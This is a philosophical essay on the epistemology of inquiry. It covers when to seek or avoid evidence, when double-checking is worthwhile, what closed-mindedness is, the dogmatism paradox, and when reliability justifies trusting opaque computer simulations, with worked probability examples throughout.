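which is less than the £50 she can have by covering her ears. An orthodox agent would value listening at 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 = 53, and would listen. The cautious agent would lose nothing by listening if she could bind herself to take the £50 whatever she heard, but then she would have no reason to listen.

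One could take this as a reason to refuse the tip or as a reason to reject the theory. For Buchak, refusing may serve the agent's ends and still be a fault in her as someone who wants to know the truth. But *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even from the standpoint of accurate belief. In any case, the exception covers only people who expect to act on what they learn, so it doesn't excuse a man who won't read his bank statement but would spend the same amount whatever it showed.

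### Paying for a check

Most checks cost something. Let r be the reliability of the source (the probability that it is right), d the share of errors that the check catches, L the loss from an uncaught error and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

(1 − r) × d × L > c.

Suppose the engineer's program returns the right beam size 95% of the time, which would be poor for real software. A hand calculation catches 80% of its errors and costs £20 of his time, and an uncaught error costs £1,000 to put right. The check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × £1,000 = £40 on average, which is more than it costs, so he should make it.

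If the beam passes, the probability that its size is wrong drops to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

A second, independent check that also caught 80% of errors would be worth only about £8, so he should stop. If the program had been right 99% of the time, even the first check would have been worth only £8, and he should have accepted the beam size without checking it. At these prices, the first check is worth making only if the program is right less than 97.5% of the time.

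The £8 is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that the second check would catch the same share of the remaining errors as the first caught of all errors. If the engineer misread a load from the architect's plans and used the same figure in his hand calculation, he will not find the mistake by doing the sum again. He can get more for his £20 if he knows where the program tends to fail and checks those beams, or if another engineer reads the plans afresh.

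Checks also raise false alarms. If a check flags a share f of the correct answers, and each false alarm costs F, the condition becomes

(1 − r) × d × L > c + r × f × F.

With f at 5% and F at £200, false alarms add £9.50 to the cost, and the engineer should still make the first check. With f at 10% and F at £300, they add £28.50. The check then costs £48.50 in all, so he should skip it.

The cost of an alarm depends on how people respond to it. At the 5% rate, the check flags 400 wrong beams and 475 right ones out of 10,000, so most alarms are false. If the engineer cannot investigate further, and changing a right size to a wrong one also costs £1,000, changing every flagged beam would save an average of £40 per beam checked but lose £47.50. He would do better to ignore the alarms, so he has no reason to run the check, even if it is free. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which guarantees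 only that free evidence does no harm on average to someone who gives it the right weight. Many of the people who switched from the correct verdict to the wrong one after searching online about a false article presumably gave their search results too much weight.

In practice, estimating r and L may be more work than making the check. The economist Frank Knight remarked in 1921 that it is rational not to deliberate when deliberating takes more effort than it is worth. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, infers from this that a simple rule about when to check can be worth having. For example, someone might always try the door after locking it, even though she nearly always knows that she has just locked it. The formula can help her choose the rule if she uses average figures for all the occasions the rule will cover.

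### Checking what one already knows

The philosopher Jessica Brown describes a student who is spending the day with a surgeon. In the morning, the surgeon examines a patient and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. In the afternoon, with the patient on the table, she stops to read the notes. Surprised, the student asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. The nurse replies that of course she knows, but asks the student to imagine what would happen if she removed the wrong one.

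Weatherson agrees that the surgeon should read the notes, and then imagines her going back to them for the seventeenth time. The nurse's answer now sounds absurd, though nothing in it has changed. Weatherson suspects that people who say we should sometimes double-check what we know will find it hard to explain why we shouldn't check a third or fourth time. But the formula explains this without considering whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. Suppose her memory is right 999 times in 1,000, a mistake would do harm worth £1,000,000, and each look at the notes catches 80% of errors and costs £20. The first look is worth £800, the second about £160, the third £32 and the fourth £6, so only the first three are worth making. The seventeenth is worth far less than a penny, even if we pretend that rereading the same page is an independent check.

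This explains why the surgeon should stop, but only by appeal to the downsides of continuing. In *Checking Again*, Friedman (2019) argues that something is wrong with endless checking even if we ignore the time it takes. Suppose you turn off the stove after breakfast, and at the door you glance back at the dial to be safe. Then you worry that you misread it, so you look again. Perhaps the dial is broken, so you feel the burner. You ask a neighbour to look, then wonder whether the neighbour is trustworthy and send a friend. Each step gives you more evidence, which is usually a good thing, so it isn't obvious what you are doing wrong, other than losing time.

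Friedman argues that checking something, unlike patting a pocket out of habit, requires wondering about the question, and that people who wonder about a question have suspended judgement on it. (It would be odd to say that you know who won the 2016 election but are curious who won it.) A person who re-checks already believes the answer, so each time she goes from belief to suspended judgement and back to belief. If each check strengthens her evidence, it must eventually become too strong for suspending judgement to be reasonable. From then on she can only keep checking by adopting an attitude that her evidence does not justify.

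Friedman's example of evidence this strong is leaving a room to fetch snacks in the middle of a conversation with Joe, then telling the host that you are agnostic about whether Joe is at the party. Friedman does not say how many checks it takes to get such strong evidence, but tentatively suggests that you have it when you know the answer and are fully aware of knowing it. Some weaker evidence justifies either believing or suspending judgement, so even a person who knows the answer may often double-check it.

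In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard argues that a person can double-check a belief without suspending judgement about it. In one of her examples, Deming knows that she locked her door but walks back to try the handle. In another, Sam is fairly confident on Thursday that he packed a small bottle of sriracha on Monday, but he looks in his bag so that his confidence will last until he travels on Saturday. Woodard calls this resilience, meaning that later evidence is less likely to make him abandon the belief. In a third, Carla's team knows from light microscopy that platelets contain dense bodies, but also looks for them with an electron microscope. The two instruments work by different physical processes, so an error that one misses may show up in the other. All of these people can know something and still have a reason to check it, unless knowledge requires complete certainty, a standard by which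 people know almost nothing.

Weatherson likewise thinks that checking is largely a search for sensitivity. A person's belief is sensitive when they would not hold it if it were false. Someone who wonders whether his kitchen scale still works cannot find out by weighing the same coffee on it again. He can learn something from a backup scale, even one he trusts less, because it would probably give a different reading if the main scale had gone wrong.

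Woodard also describes two students in a maths exam. One prepared thoroughly, finished early and is checking her answers. The other knew many of the same answers but has no time left to check them. If checking suspended belief, the careful student would temporarily lose knowledge that the careless one still has, which seems backwards. Friedman could reply that the loss lasts a few seconds and leaves her better off, so I would not rely on this example alone.

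Some of this dispute is about the word "inquiry". Friedman and Woodard agree that Deming believed the door was locked when she left, that she is less than certain now, that she may go back once, and that checking eventually becomes irrational. But for Friedman she is inquiring only if she has reopened the question in a way that involves suspending judgement, while for Woodard it is enough that she is looking for evidence and is open to finding that she was wrong. If we had a separate word for each meaning, neither would have to change their description of what Deming does.

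They would still disagree about what is going on in her mind, which is a factual question, though a hard one to settle. Suppose a colleague asks Deming, as she turns back, whether the office is locked. If she says "yes, I'm just making sure", it would be strange to insist that she has no view. If she says "I don't know any more", Friedman's description fits her better. Probably there are people of both kinds, and some who believe the office is locked when they turn back but are no longer sure by the time they reach the door.

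The claim that evidence can be too good to justify further doubt is also substantive, whatever we call the checking. Suppose that looking at the stove took no time or effort. The cost formula would then allow an eleventh look if it had even a tiny chance of catching an error. Friedman would still object to the doubt that prompts it, and this seems right, because someone who has felt a cold burner and heard from two witnesses has no good reason to be agnostic. Good's theorem does not contradict this, because Friedman does not object to receiving more evidence. If the building's superintendent happens to ring with the news that your stove is off, Friedman says, you need not block your ears.

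There is also disagreement over whether inquiry aims at knowledge, but it matters less here than it first appears to, because both sides expect Deming to walk back to the door and think she may. Critics of the view say that Deming cannot be aiming at knowledge, because she already has it. Haziza, in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, replies that people can rationally pursue an aim they have already achieved. For example, a woman knocks on her flatmate's door at seven to wake her for an interview, not knowing that the flatmate woke two minutes earlier. In the same way, a person who double-checks may be making sure that she knows.

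### A warning about one's own reasoning

In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Palmira argues that a person is sometimes required to check again, not just permitted to. Andrea adds up the prices of her dinner in her head and concludes that she owes $45. A trustworthy person then tells her that she has taken a pill that is very likely to spoil her arithmetic without her noticing. In fact the pill has had no effect and her sum is right, but she has no way of knowing that. The news gives her a reason to doubt her working, much like learning that the clinic has mixed up two patients' scans, but no reason to think that the bill isn't $45.

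Palmira holds that anyone who receives a strong enough warning of this kind ought to double-check. Andrea can do so directly, by using a calculator or asking the manager, or indirectly, by finding out whether the pill is working or whether her informant knows anything about pills. The duty exists because checking is a reliable habit. Pills normally work as intended, so people who check after such warnings usually find real mistakes, even though Andrea will not.

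Palmira concludes from this that Andrea is not entitled to keep her belief about the total. If she were, she would be entitled to treat the total as settled, but if she ought to double-check it, she ought not to treat it as settled. Most philosophers who reach the same conclusion argue in the opposite order, holding that the warning defeats Andrea's belief and that this is why it makes sense to check. Palmira's order avoids some disputed principles about how a person's beliefs should fit her beliefs about her own rationality. On this argument, Woodard's Deming can also go on believing that her door is locked, because she is permitted to check it but has no duty to.

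A duty like this could become endless if, say, fifty trustworthy people warned Andrea about the pill, one after another. Palmira replies that each time Andrea checked and got $45 again, she would gain evidence that she was reliable about the bill, until a further warning was no longer strong enough to matter. And if she had already used a calculator and asked the manager, a warning about her mental arithmetic would not cast doubt on those results. Similarly, Weatherson says that a person who has worked out an answer by two different methods usually need not do the work a third time when she meets someone who disagrees.

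Using the cost formula usually leads to the same choice as a special duty to check would. If the warning cut the reliability of Andrea's arithmetic from 99% to 50%, a check that caught 80% of errors would be worth fifty times as much as before. The formula and the duty lead to different conclusions when the answer hardly matters or there is no time to check. In Palmira's example, Andrea is running late to meet a friend at the airport. Palmira thinks Andrea should go but still has an epistemic duty to check, which the practical reasons outweigh. David Thorstad, among others, doubts that inquiry has any epistemic norms of its own. He and Palmira could accept the same definition of inquiry and still disagree about whether Andrea has left a duty unfulfilled.

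Palmira's main evidence for the duty is that a friend could fairly trust Andrea's sums less if Andrea had time to check and didn't. But the friend might lose trust in her because she went on believing the total, not because she failed to check it. Suppose Andrea had said she was no longer sure of the total, put $60 on the table and run for a taxi. She would not have checked anything, but it is hard to see why her friend should think worse of her arithmetic or judgement.

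## When does declining to reconsider show a closed mind?

Someone who has felt a cold burner and heard from two witnesses that the stove is off can refuse to go back and check without being closed-minded. Battaly's *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?* describes Paul, who also refuses to reconsider, but with much less excuse. He believes that people who commit crimes are broken and nobody can fix them. When a conversation turns to educating prisoners, he calls the idea ridiculous and stops listening. When he sees an article in favour of programmes for people leaving prison, he thinks it silly and scrolls past.

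Paul fits Battaly's definition of closed-mindedness, an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. He notices rival ideas but rejects them without considering their merits. Other people are closed-minded because they fail to notice rival ideas or never look beyond the friends who agree with them. People can also be closed-minded about questions, methods and sources. Battaly's example in Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* (2017) is a person who won't treat poor Americans as a source of information about their own poverty because she assumes they only want to protect their welfare payments.

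Listening is not enough to make a person open-minded. A conspiracy theorist may hear you out, describe your view fairly and reply with relevant evidence, hoping to convert you but with no intention of changing her own mind. Battaly is inclined to call this behaviour charity or civility.

More surprisingly, the words "or inability" cover a man whose upbringing has left him unable to see poor people as credible, even if he sincerely wants to consider every side. Battaly counts him as closed-minded, though less blameworthy. Many people use the term only as an accusation and would hesitate to apply it to him. The distinction between unwilling and unable is still worth keeping, because a person who has never come across the other side may only need a book about it, which Paul would not read.

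Paul is also dogmatic, which for Battaly means being unwilling to engage seriously with relevant alternatives to a belief one already holds. Pauline has no opinion about prisoners when she first sees the evidence, and she ignores whatever suggests that the programmes work. She is closed-minded, but she can't be dogmatic because she has no existing belief. Someone can also be dogmatic about a true belief, or be closed-minded about prisons and open-minded about everything else.

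### Which options are relevant

Nobody is closed-minded for ignoring the suggestion that 2 + 2 = 5. Battaly says the same about ignoring the claims that the earth is flat and that the Holocaust never happened, at least in ordinary surroundings, because these options are not relevant. Most disputes about whether someone is closed-minded therefore depend on what makes an option relevant. Externalists say the option must be objectively likely to be true, while internalists say the person must have good reason to think it likely.

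These tests give different results for people who have been misled. In a remote village, every teacher and every book might tell a girl that criminals never change. She may then have good reason to think the alternative unlikely, so on the internalist test she can ignore it without being closed-minded. On the externalist test she is closed-minded, though hardly to blame. Paul can't use the internalist test as an excuse unless he has good reasons for finding rival ideas implausible.

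The internalist test seems better for judging a person's character. The patient who hasn't heard about the mixed-up scans isn't closed-minded for never considering the possibility, however likely it is. She would be closed-minded if someone told her about the mix-up and she refused to discuss it. But by this test the girl in the village isn't closed-minded either, and Battaly wants to say that surroundings like hers can make a person closed-minded.

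Neither test specifies how likely an option must be to count as relevant. Battaly assumes that practical and moral stakes do not affect relevance, so someone who refuses to discuss an irrelevant claim may be callous or uncivil but not closed-minded. If so, a surgeon who is almost certain which kidney to remove, and does not reread the notes, may be reckless without being closed-minded.

Lack of time can also make it hard to tell whether someone is closed-minded. Battaly imagines having promised to bring a pavlova to a friend's party. She reads recipes by 20 celebrity bakers and ignores the other ten million that Google offers. She calls this a tough case, but it seems fairly easy, because the baker is still willing to engage with other recipes. If a guest pointed out that hers left out the egg whites, she would look at another one.

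Battaly also describes researchers close to a discovery who ignore a new paper to finish their own work. She considers this closed-minded, but thinks it sometimes produces more knowledge than it prevents.

### Surroundings full of falsehoods

Battaly makes the more ambitious claim that even a settled disposition to be closed-minded can be a virtue. The argument starts from a well-known example in which a driver sees a barn. Normally she has no need to wonder whether it is a painted front. If she enters a county full of fake barns, that possibility becomes relevant, even if the barn she is looking at is real. Perhaps a false claim can become relevant in the same way, by being everywhere. The slogan "ignorance is strength" is everywhere in Oceania, the dictatorship in George Orwell's *1984*, so a person there who refuses to consider it would count as closed-minded.

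Battaly thinks she should still refuse to reconsider the slogan, provided she knows it is false. Refusing lets her keep the true beliefs that the Ministry of Truth is trying hard to change, and leaves her time for better questions. Arguing with the Ministry's supporters would probably be futile, and it would also repeat the slogans and make them seem worth debating. The refusal is a virtue only in the sense that it has better effects on what people believe and know than the alternatives would. Battaly calls it "burdened", borrowing Lisa Tessman's term for traits that help people survive in bad conditions.

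Battaly says the person should be closed-minded only about options that conflict with what they know, and can be open-minded with reliable friends. Moral or political reasons for talking to the other side may outweigh the reasons for being closed-minded. Battaly leaves open whether someone in such a place still has knowledge, since anyone who reconsidered a belief there could so easily go wrong. She also advises caution about applying the argument to the present day.

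That caution is necessary because anyone can claim to be surrounded by falsehoods, as people in Oceania are. Paul could say that the newspapers are full of sentimental lies about prisoners and that he is protecting what he knows. Battaly's advice is not meant for him, because he doesn't know that criminals are irredeemable. But he thinks he does, so he would follow the advice with a clear conscience.

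It would help to require evidence that one's surroundings are hostile, beyond the fact that they contradict one's beliefs. Winston Smith, the hero of *1984*, has such evidence because his job is to alter old newspapers for the Ministry. Paul can only point out that the papers disagree with him. This requirement would rule out the many people whose only complaint is that they keep hearing the opposite of what they believe, but it isn't a complete safeguard, since conspiracy theorists often have what looks to them like proof of forgery.

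### Does an open mind lead to the truth?

Quassim Cassam takes a less favourable view of closed-mindedness. Cardiff University's *How Closed-Mindedness Obstructs Effective Inquiry* (2017) describes it as an intellectual vice, meaning a trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically, though not invariably, obstructs gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. The article's example is George W. Bush as portrayed by John Nixon, a CIA analyst who briefed him twice. Nixon thought that Bush valued decisiveness over accuracy and was interested only in evidence that fitted his preconceptions, including the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Two briefings are limited evidence of a man's character, but Nixon's account illustrates the kind of obstruction Cassam has in mind.

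The psychologist Arie Kruglanski traces closed-mindedness to a need for closure, which can be either a desire for any firm answer in place of confusion or ambiguity (nonspecific) or a strong preference for one particular answer (specific). Cassam thinks that good inquirers need some desire for closure, or they would never finish an inquiry, but that it mustn't blind them to contrary evidence. Closed-mindedness is also hard to detect in oneself, because noticing it requires some open-mindedness.

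Carter and Gordon argue in *Openmindedness and Truth* that open-mindedness leads to truth only under certain conditions, though we might expect it to do so generally if closed-mindedness obstructs knowledge. The conditions depend on a person's existing beliefs and her surroundings. If her beliefs about physics are mostly true, dogmatism protects her from error. In a place where everything is as it appears and everyone tells the truth, even a gullible person does as well as an open-minded one.

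Whether open-mindedness improves a person's beliefs depends on her circumstances, as some invented figures show. Suppose she holds 100 beliefs and hears a case against each. If she is dogmatic, she keeps them all, whereas if she is open-minded, she gives up 10% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. With 70 true beliefs, the open-minded person loses 7 truths and 18 falsehoods. With 95 true beliefs, she loses 9.5 truths and only 3 falsehoods, so she would have done better to be dogmatic. In Orwell's Oceania, where skilled propagandists argue for the falsehoods, she might give up 40% of her true beliefs and only 20% of her false ones. Even with 70 true beliefs, she would then lose 28 truths and 6 falsehoods.

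Jack Kwong objects that this confuses open-mindedness with mere openness. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood describe a philosophy student who, in 16 weeks, becomes a Platonist, an empiricist, a sceptic and a Kantian, giving up each theory as soon as she hears the next. Kwong thinks a genuinely open-minded person also watches for her own biases, weighs the evidence and judges when a question deserves reopening. He concludes that open-mindedness leads to truth without qualification, because these habits should screen out falsehoods.

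In *Is Open-Mindedness Truth-Conducive?*, Madison accepts the richer description but not the conclusion. Alys, who is learning Welsh, asks her teacher whether any community outside Britain speaks it natively. The teacher mischievously says no, although there is one in Patagonia. Alys's belief is false, but it is reasonable because she is open-minded and has no reason to doubt him. If everyone around her misled her in this way, all her beliefs might be reasonable but false. Good habits of thought make beliefs more rational, but whether they also make beliefs true depends on the person's surroundings.

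In James Montmarquet's version of the objection, a demon ensures that Galileo's curiosity and openness always lead him to false beliefs, while his lazy, dogmatic brother Schmalileo always arrives at the truth. It would be absurd to conclude that Schmalileo is the one with the intellectual virtues.

Madison is right that open-mindedness doesn't guarantee truth, but a person can reasonably reconsider an opinion without a guarantee. It is enough if, where she lives, good arguments change her mind more often than bad ones and enough of her beliefs are doubtful. Cassam's account requires no more than this, because closed-mindedness can systematically obstruct knowledge without doing so in every case.

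### Knowing in advance that the other side is wrong

The most troubling argument for a closed mind applies even in ordinary circumstances. Saul Kripke set it out in a talk in 1972, and *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes it step by step. We can illustrate it with Roy Sorensen's example, in which you have left your car in a car park.

1. You know that your car is in the car park.
2. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't there is misleading, because it points to a false conclusion.
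3. So you know that any such evidence is misleading.
4. Accepting it would cost you a true belief, which is the only thing you want to avoid.
5. So you should resolve now to ignore any such evidence.

Then your friend Doug says he saw a car just like yours on the back of a tow truck. You dismiss this as misleading, and do the same when the towing company rings. When you reach the car park and can't see your car, you dismiss that too.

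Gilbert Harman's reply, which Biro (2022), in *"Dogmatism" and Dogmatism*, quotes, is that getting new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug speaks, you know where the car is. Once he has spoken, you may no longer know it, and then you no longer know that his report is misleading. Suppose that the chance of a tow was 1 in 1,000, that Doug would report a tow 90% of the time if it happened and that he would report one by mistake 1 time in 1,000 if it didn't. His report raises the probability that your car has gone to

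(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 47%.

If Doug is a prankster who would say this on 1 day in 20 whatever had happened to the car, his report doesn't raise the probability. Biro likewise thinks that whether ignoring Doug is dogmatic depends on things like his track record.

Harman explains why you shouldn't ignore evidence once you have it, but Kripke pointed out that his own concern was a resolution made in advance. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, asks why you shouldn't take a pill now, while you still know where the car is, to stop you from ever changing your mind. Another way to protect your opinion would be to avoid anyone who might disagree with you.

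*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts part of the conclusion. If a cup in front of a dying woman contains a cure for everything, in one sense she should drink it, even if she has no idea what it is. In the same objective sense, perhaps a person should ignore evidence against anything she really knows. The paper also argues that she can see that she should, if she knows that she knows it and cares only about keeping true beliefs. Biro answers that people can act only on what they think they know, which is sometimes false. Michael Veber similarly worries about the rule that people may disregard evidence they know is misleading, because in practice they would also use it to disregard evidence they only think is misleading.

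Fallibilists hold that almost everything we know has some chance of being false. They can answer that if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that your car has gone, Good's theorem applies, so free evidence cannot make your decision worse on average. The pill would take away the small chance of discovering a serious mistake and give you nothing in return. Salow objects that this answer either leaves knowledge little role in deciding what to do or implies that we lose knowledge whenever the decision matters.

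Salow's own answer is that someone who trusts what she has read normally has no reason to avoid reading more. Someone who learns from the *Times* that Arsenal won may realise that a different result in the *Guardian* would make her give up the belief. But if she trusts the *Times*, she normally expects the *Guardian* to report the same result. If she thought the *Guardian* might well report a different one, she would often have grounds for doubt already. Salow adds that, even if there are exceptions, the reader should compare reading with not reading on the supposition that reading makes a difference. It does so only if the *Guardian* contains strong evidence against her belief, and on that supposition she can't take for granted that the belief is true.

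This is ingenious, and it suits people who dislike attaching probabilities to what they know. For everyone else, the fallibilist answer seems sufficient. It explains why you should still answer the phone even though you know where your car is.

The puzzle returns in another form if inquiry aims at knowledge. Carter and Hawthorne, in *Dogmatism & Inquiry*, imagine a bag of three balls, each red or black, with at least one of each colour. You draw a ball, put it back and draw again. You are twice as likely to draw a red if there are two red balls as if there is one, so each red doubles the odds that there are two and each black halves them. If the odds start even, they reach 1,024 to 1 once you have drawn ten more reds than blacks. If there really are two red balls, you then plausibly know it. Ten blacks in a row would bring the odds back to even and destroy that knowledge. More draws seem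 to offer no new knowledge of the contents and might take away what you have, so it looks as though you must stop.

The same reasoning implies that a traveller who has read on a timetable that her train leaves from platform 2 must not glance at the departures board. Carter and Hawthorne agree that this is odd. They reply that a person can know something without knowing that she knows it, and that more evidence of the same kind can give her that further knowledge. If the traveller cares about knowing that she knows, she has a reason to look. In *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism*, Brown rejects replies that explain the usefulness of the extra evidence by saying that it answers some other question.

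The danger of losing knowledge by looking at more evidence is very small. If there are two red balls in the bag, the chance that the next ten draws are all black is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. Someone who stopped checking departures boards for fear of losing her knowledge would be guarding against something much less likely than a platform change.

### Arguments one cannot answer

The hardest case for an open-minded person is when she has studied an argument and can't find a flaw in it, but is sure that its conclusion is false. John Stuart Mill wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," and he thought that anyone who couldn't refute the other side should suspend judgement. Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that people in this position can often still know that the conclusion is false and remain confident of it.

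Fantl says you are open-minded towards an argument only if you are willing to become less confident in your opinion if you spend significant time on the argument, find every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. He also requires you to follow good procedures, such as checking the evidence carefully, and not to let prejudice or fear stop the argument from persuading you. This definition is narrower than Kwong's. Fantl needs it to be, because if open-mindedness included knowing when not to reconsider, he would have little to object to.

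In some cases, people clearly still know something even though they can't explain away an argument or evidence against it. Someone who can't find the mistake in a trick proof that 1 = 0 still knows that 1 isn't 0, and someone who can't explain how a magician produced a rabbit knows that it didn't appear from nowhere. In Fantl's best example, you have committed a murder and then learn that the weapon has another person's fingerprints on it. You can't explain the fingerprints, and they would convince many people that you are innocent, but you still know that you did it.

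Fantl extends this to ethics, politics and religion. Failing to find a flaw in an argument is only weak evidence that it has none, especially if you are an amateur in the methods it uses. Suppose an amateur would find no flaw in 90% of statistical arguments for true conclusions and 80% of those for false ones. If she starts out 95% sure that a conclusion is false, finding no flaw in an argument for it should leave her about 94% sure. A statistician who would find no flaw in 90% of the arguments for true conclusions but only 10% of those for false ones should drop from 95% to about 68%. The amateur can therefore stay more confident than the expert, provided that her own belief rests on something she does understand. *Let Me Think About It More* (Ballantyne 2024) questions whether being an amateur makes it easier for knowledge to survive in this way.

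The arithmetic supports Fantl, but it doesn't account for who else accepts the argument. A parent who can't find a mistake in an epidemiologist's case for a vaccine may say, correctly, that he is easily fooled by statistics. His failure to find a mistake is then almost no evidence that the case is sound, but this doesn't weaken the evidence that almost all epidemiologists have failed to find one too. Fantl's amateur can safely ignore an argument that impresses only her, or that the relevant experts have rejected, but she needs a much better reason to ignore one that they accept.

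Cassam denies that knowledge survives in the way Fantl describes. He thinks a person who closed-mindedly dismisses relevant evidence she can't refute loses her justification, and her knowledge with it. Ernest Sosa takes a middle position, on which she keeps what he calls animal knowledge but cannot have reflective knowledge. The murderer's case makes it hard to accept that Cassam's view holds in every case, but the murderer vividly remembers the event, and few people have anything comparable to support their views on the minimum wage.

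Fantl also argues that if you know an argument is misleading, you usually shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, since that means being willing to move towards a falsehood. He thinks you often shouldn't engage closed-mindedly either, because if you pretend to be persuadable so that the other person will listen, you deceive them, and if you debate politely, you may make a dangerous view look respectable. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that closed-minded engagement can be fruitful. That seems right in at least some cases. A doctor can tell a worried parent that she won't change her mind about vaccines, then ask him what he is afraid of and answer him honestly.

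Veber's worry also applies here. Fantl permits closed-mindedness for people who know, but in most controversies the people on the other side think they know too. Fantl admits he is much more comfortable with his own closed-mindedness than with other people's, and Paul would presumably feel the same way.

### What silence reveals

A person's friends can't see whether she knows something or only thinks she does, but they can see which claims she challenges. Some claims are anomalous, meaning that they conflict with something she has good reason to believe. Suppose an understanding person challenges 5% of ordinary claims and 80% of anomalous ones. A closed-minded person, who has decided to accept whatever her favourite doctor says, also challenges 5% of ordinary claims but only 10% of anomalous ones.

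If the doctor makes an ordinary claim, the closed-minded person and the understanding person both stay silent 95% of the time, so we can't tell them apart by their silence, even if it happens a hundred times. If he makes an anomalous claim, the closed-minded person stays silent 90% of the time and the understanding person 20%, so silence is 4.5 times as likely from the closed-minded person. Someone who seemed equally likely to be either is now about 82% likely to be closed-minded. If only one person in ten is closed-minded to begin with, the probability rises to just a third, so we shouldn't conclude that someone is closed-minded from a single silence.

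Someone who constantly challenges claims can be just as insensitive to evidence. A third person who challenges 90% of claims, whether or not they are anomalous, looks more independent than the others, but his objections don't help us identify the anomalous ones. If 1 claim in 20 is anomalous, we can calculate, for each of the three people, how likely a claim they challenge is to be anomalous.

| Person | Challenges ordinary claims | Challenges anomalous claims | Chance that a challenged claim is anomalous |
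|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| Closed-minded | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Reflexive challenger | 90% | 90% | 5% |

When the reflexive challenger objects to a claim, the chance that it is anomalous stays at 5%. He challenges more of the anomalous claims than the understanding person does, but he also challenges 90% of the ordinary ones, and anyone who investigated all his objections would spend 95% of the effort on ordinary claims.

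Real silences are harder to interpret. A claim that looks anomalous to an onlooker may not look that way to someone who knows more. An engineer might say nothing about a surprisingly deep beam because he knows that a shallower one would let the floor bounce. People also keep quiet out of fear or politeness. A patient who is too frightened to question her surgeon may challenge as few anomalous claims as a closed-minded person does, and hearing her stay silent a second time would reveal little more about why. Her brother could find out more by asking her privately what she thought of the claim.

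Psychologists usually rely on questionnaires instead. Those on actively open-minded thinking measure, roughly, whether people think they should look for evidence against their own beliefs and take it seriously. Others measure the need for closure or intellectual humility, and some humility scales include a willingness to revise one's beliefs. Philosophers often separate humility from open-mindedness. On one influential account, which Madison mentions, humility means attending to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Fantl similarly describes humility as an attitude towards oneself, whereas open-mindedness concerns other people's arguments. Someone could therefore score highly on humility because she readily admits her ignorance, and still refuse to listen to any criticism of her doctor.

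If Cassam is right that closed-mindedness is hard to notice in oneself, people may misreport how open-minded they are. Even with accurate self-reports, a study of whether open-minded people trust experts more could mislead, because the result depends on which experts it asks about. Suppose open-minded people trust 90% of reliable experts and 20% of unreliable ones, while closed-minded people trust 55% of each. If a study asks about equal numbers of reliable and unreliable experts, both groups will trust 55% of them on average, and the correlation between open-mindedness and trust will be zero. Open-minded people will look more trusting if the study asks only about reliable experts, and more suspicious if it asks only about unreliable ones. To detect the difference, researchers would have to vary how reliable the experts were and measure whether people's trust changed with it.

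## When does understanding a system justify accepting its outputs?

An engineer whose program specifies a surprisingly deep beam may accept it without checking, either because the program has sized hundreds of beams correctly or because he knows how it works and can see why this beam came out deep. Usually people have only the track record. Few people who press a calculator's square-root key know what method it uses, and for decades psychiatrists prescribed lithium with trials showing that it steadied patients' moods but no agreed explanation of how. It can therefore be reasonable to accept an output without understanding the system that produced it, and the harder question is what understanding adds.

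Understanding a system helps people judge how far its track record applies. Nguyen mentions climbers who have to decide whether to trust an old rope. New ropes from the same factory may have an excellent record, but the climbers also need to know what has happened to this one. A climber who knows that sunlight and grit weaken nylon can ask where the rope has been and look for damage that might otherwise go unnoticed until the rope breaks.

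### Computations that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) take this to mean that the person can't access all the steps that justify the result and can't survey them, that is, check every one in a finite time. Someone who knows how a processor's circuits work could survey a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could survey a simulation of the world's weather. If people had to survey a computation before believing its result, they would have to give up much of modern science.

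Durán and Formanek's answer is computational reliabilism. It adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If that machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's is more likely to be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is only luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, a person who believes a claim because of a reliable computer simulation is justified in believing it, even though she can't follow what the computer did.

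An epidemiologist who simulates next winter's flu has nothing to compare the result with until the winter is over, so she needs other signs of reliability. Durán and Formanek describe four. The first is verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether those equations describe the world well enough for the purpose. An engineer might verify a program that predicts how beams bend by comparing its answers with hand calculations, and validate it by loading real beams and measuring how far they bend. The second sign is robustness analysis, which looks for results that survive large changes to the model. The third is the history of successes and failures with the same techniques, and the fourth is expert judgement. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement rather weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, but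 they accept that climate scientists rely on it heavily because they have too little data to validate their models well.

They illustrate robustness with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy by Marco Ajelli and colleagues. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into areas linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the share of people infected was 5% to 10% larger in the second. Because the models differ so much in structure, their agreement is a reason to think the timing isn't a quirk of either. But Ajelli's team gave both models the same starting conditions, so the agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in those conditions.

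Every test of reliability raises the question of whether the test itself is reliable. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random, and if the random-number generator is faulty, the researchers can't trust the results. Goldman's theory avoids this regress because it requires the process to be reliable but doesn't require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek want scientists to keep defending their methods, so they require researchers who rely on a test to give reasons for thinking it reliable. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. In practice, researchers have to stop when another check would take more effort than it is worth.

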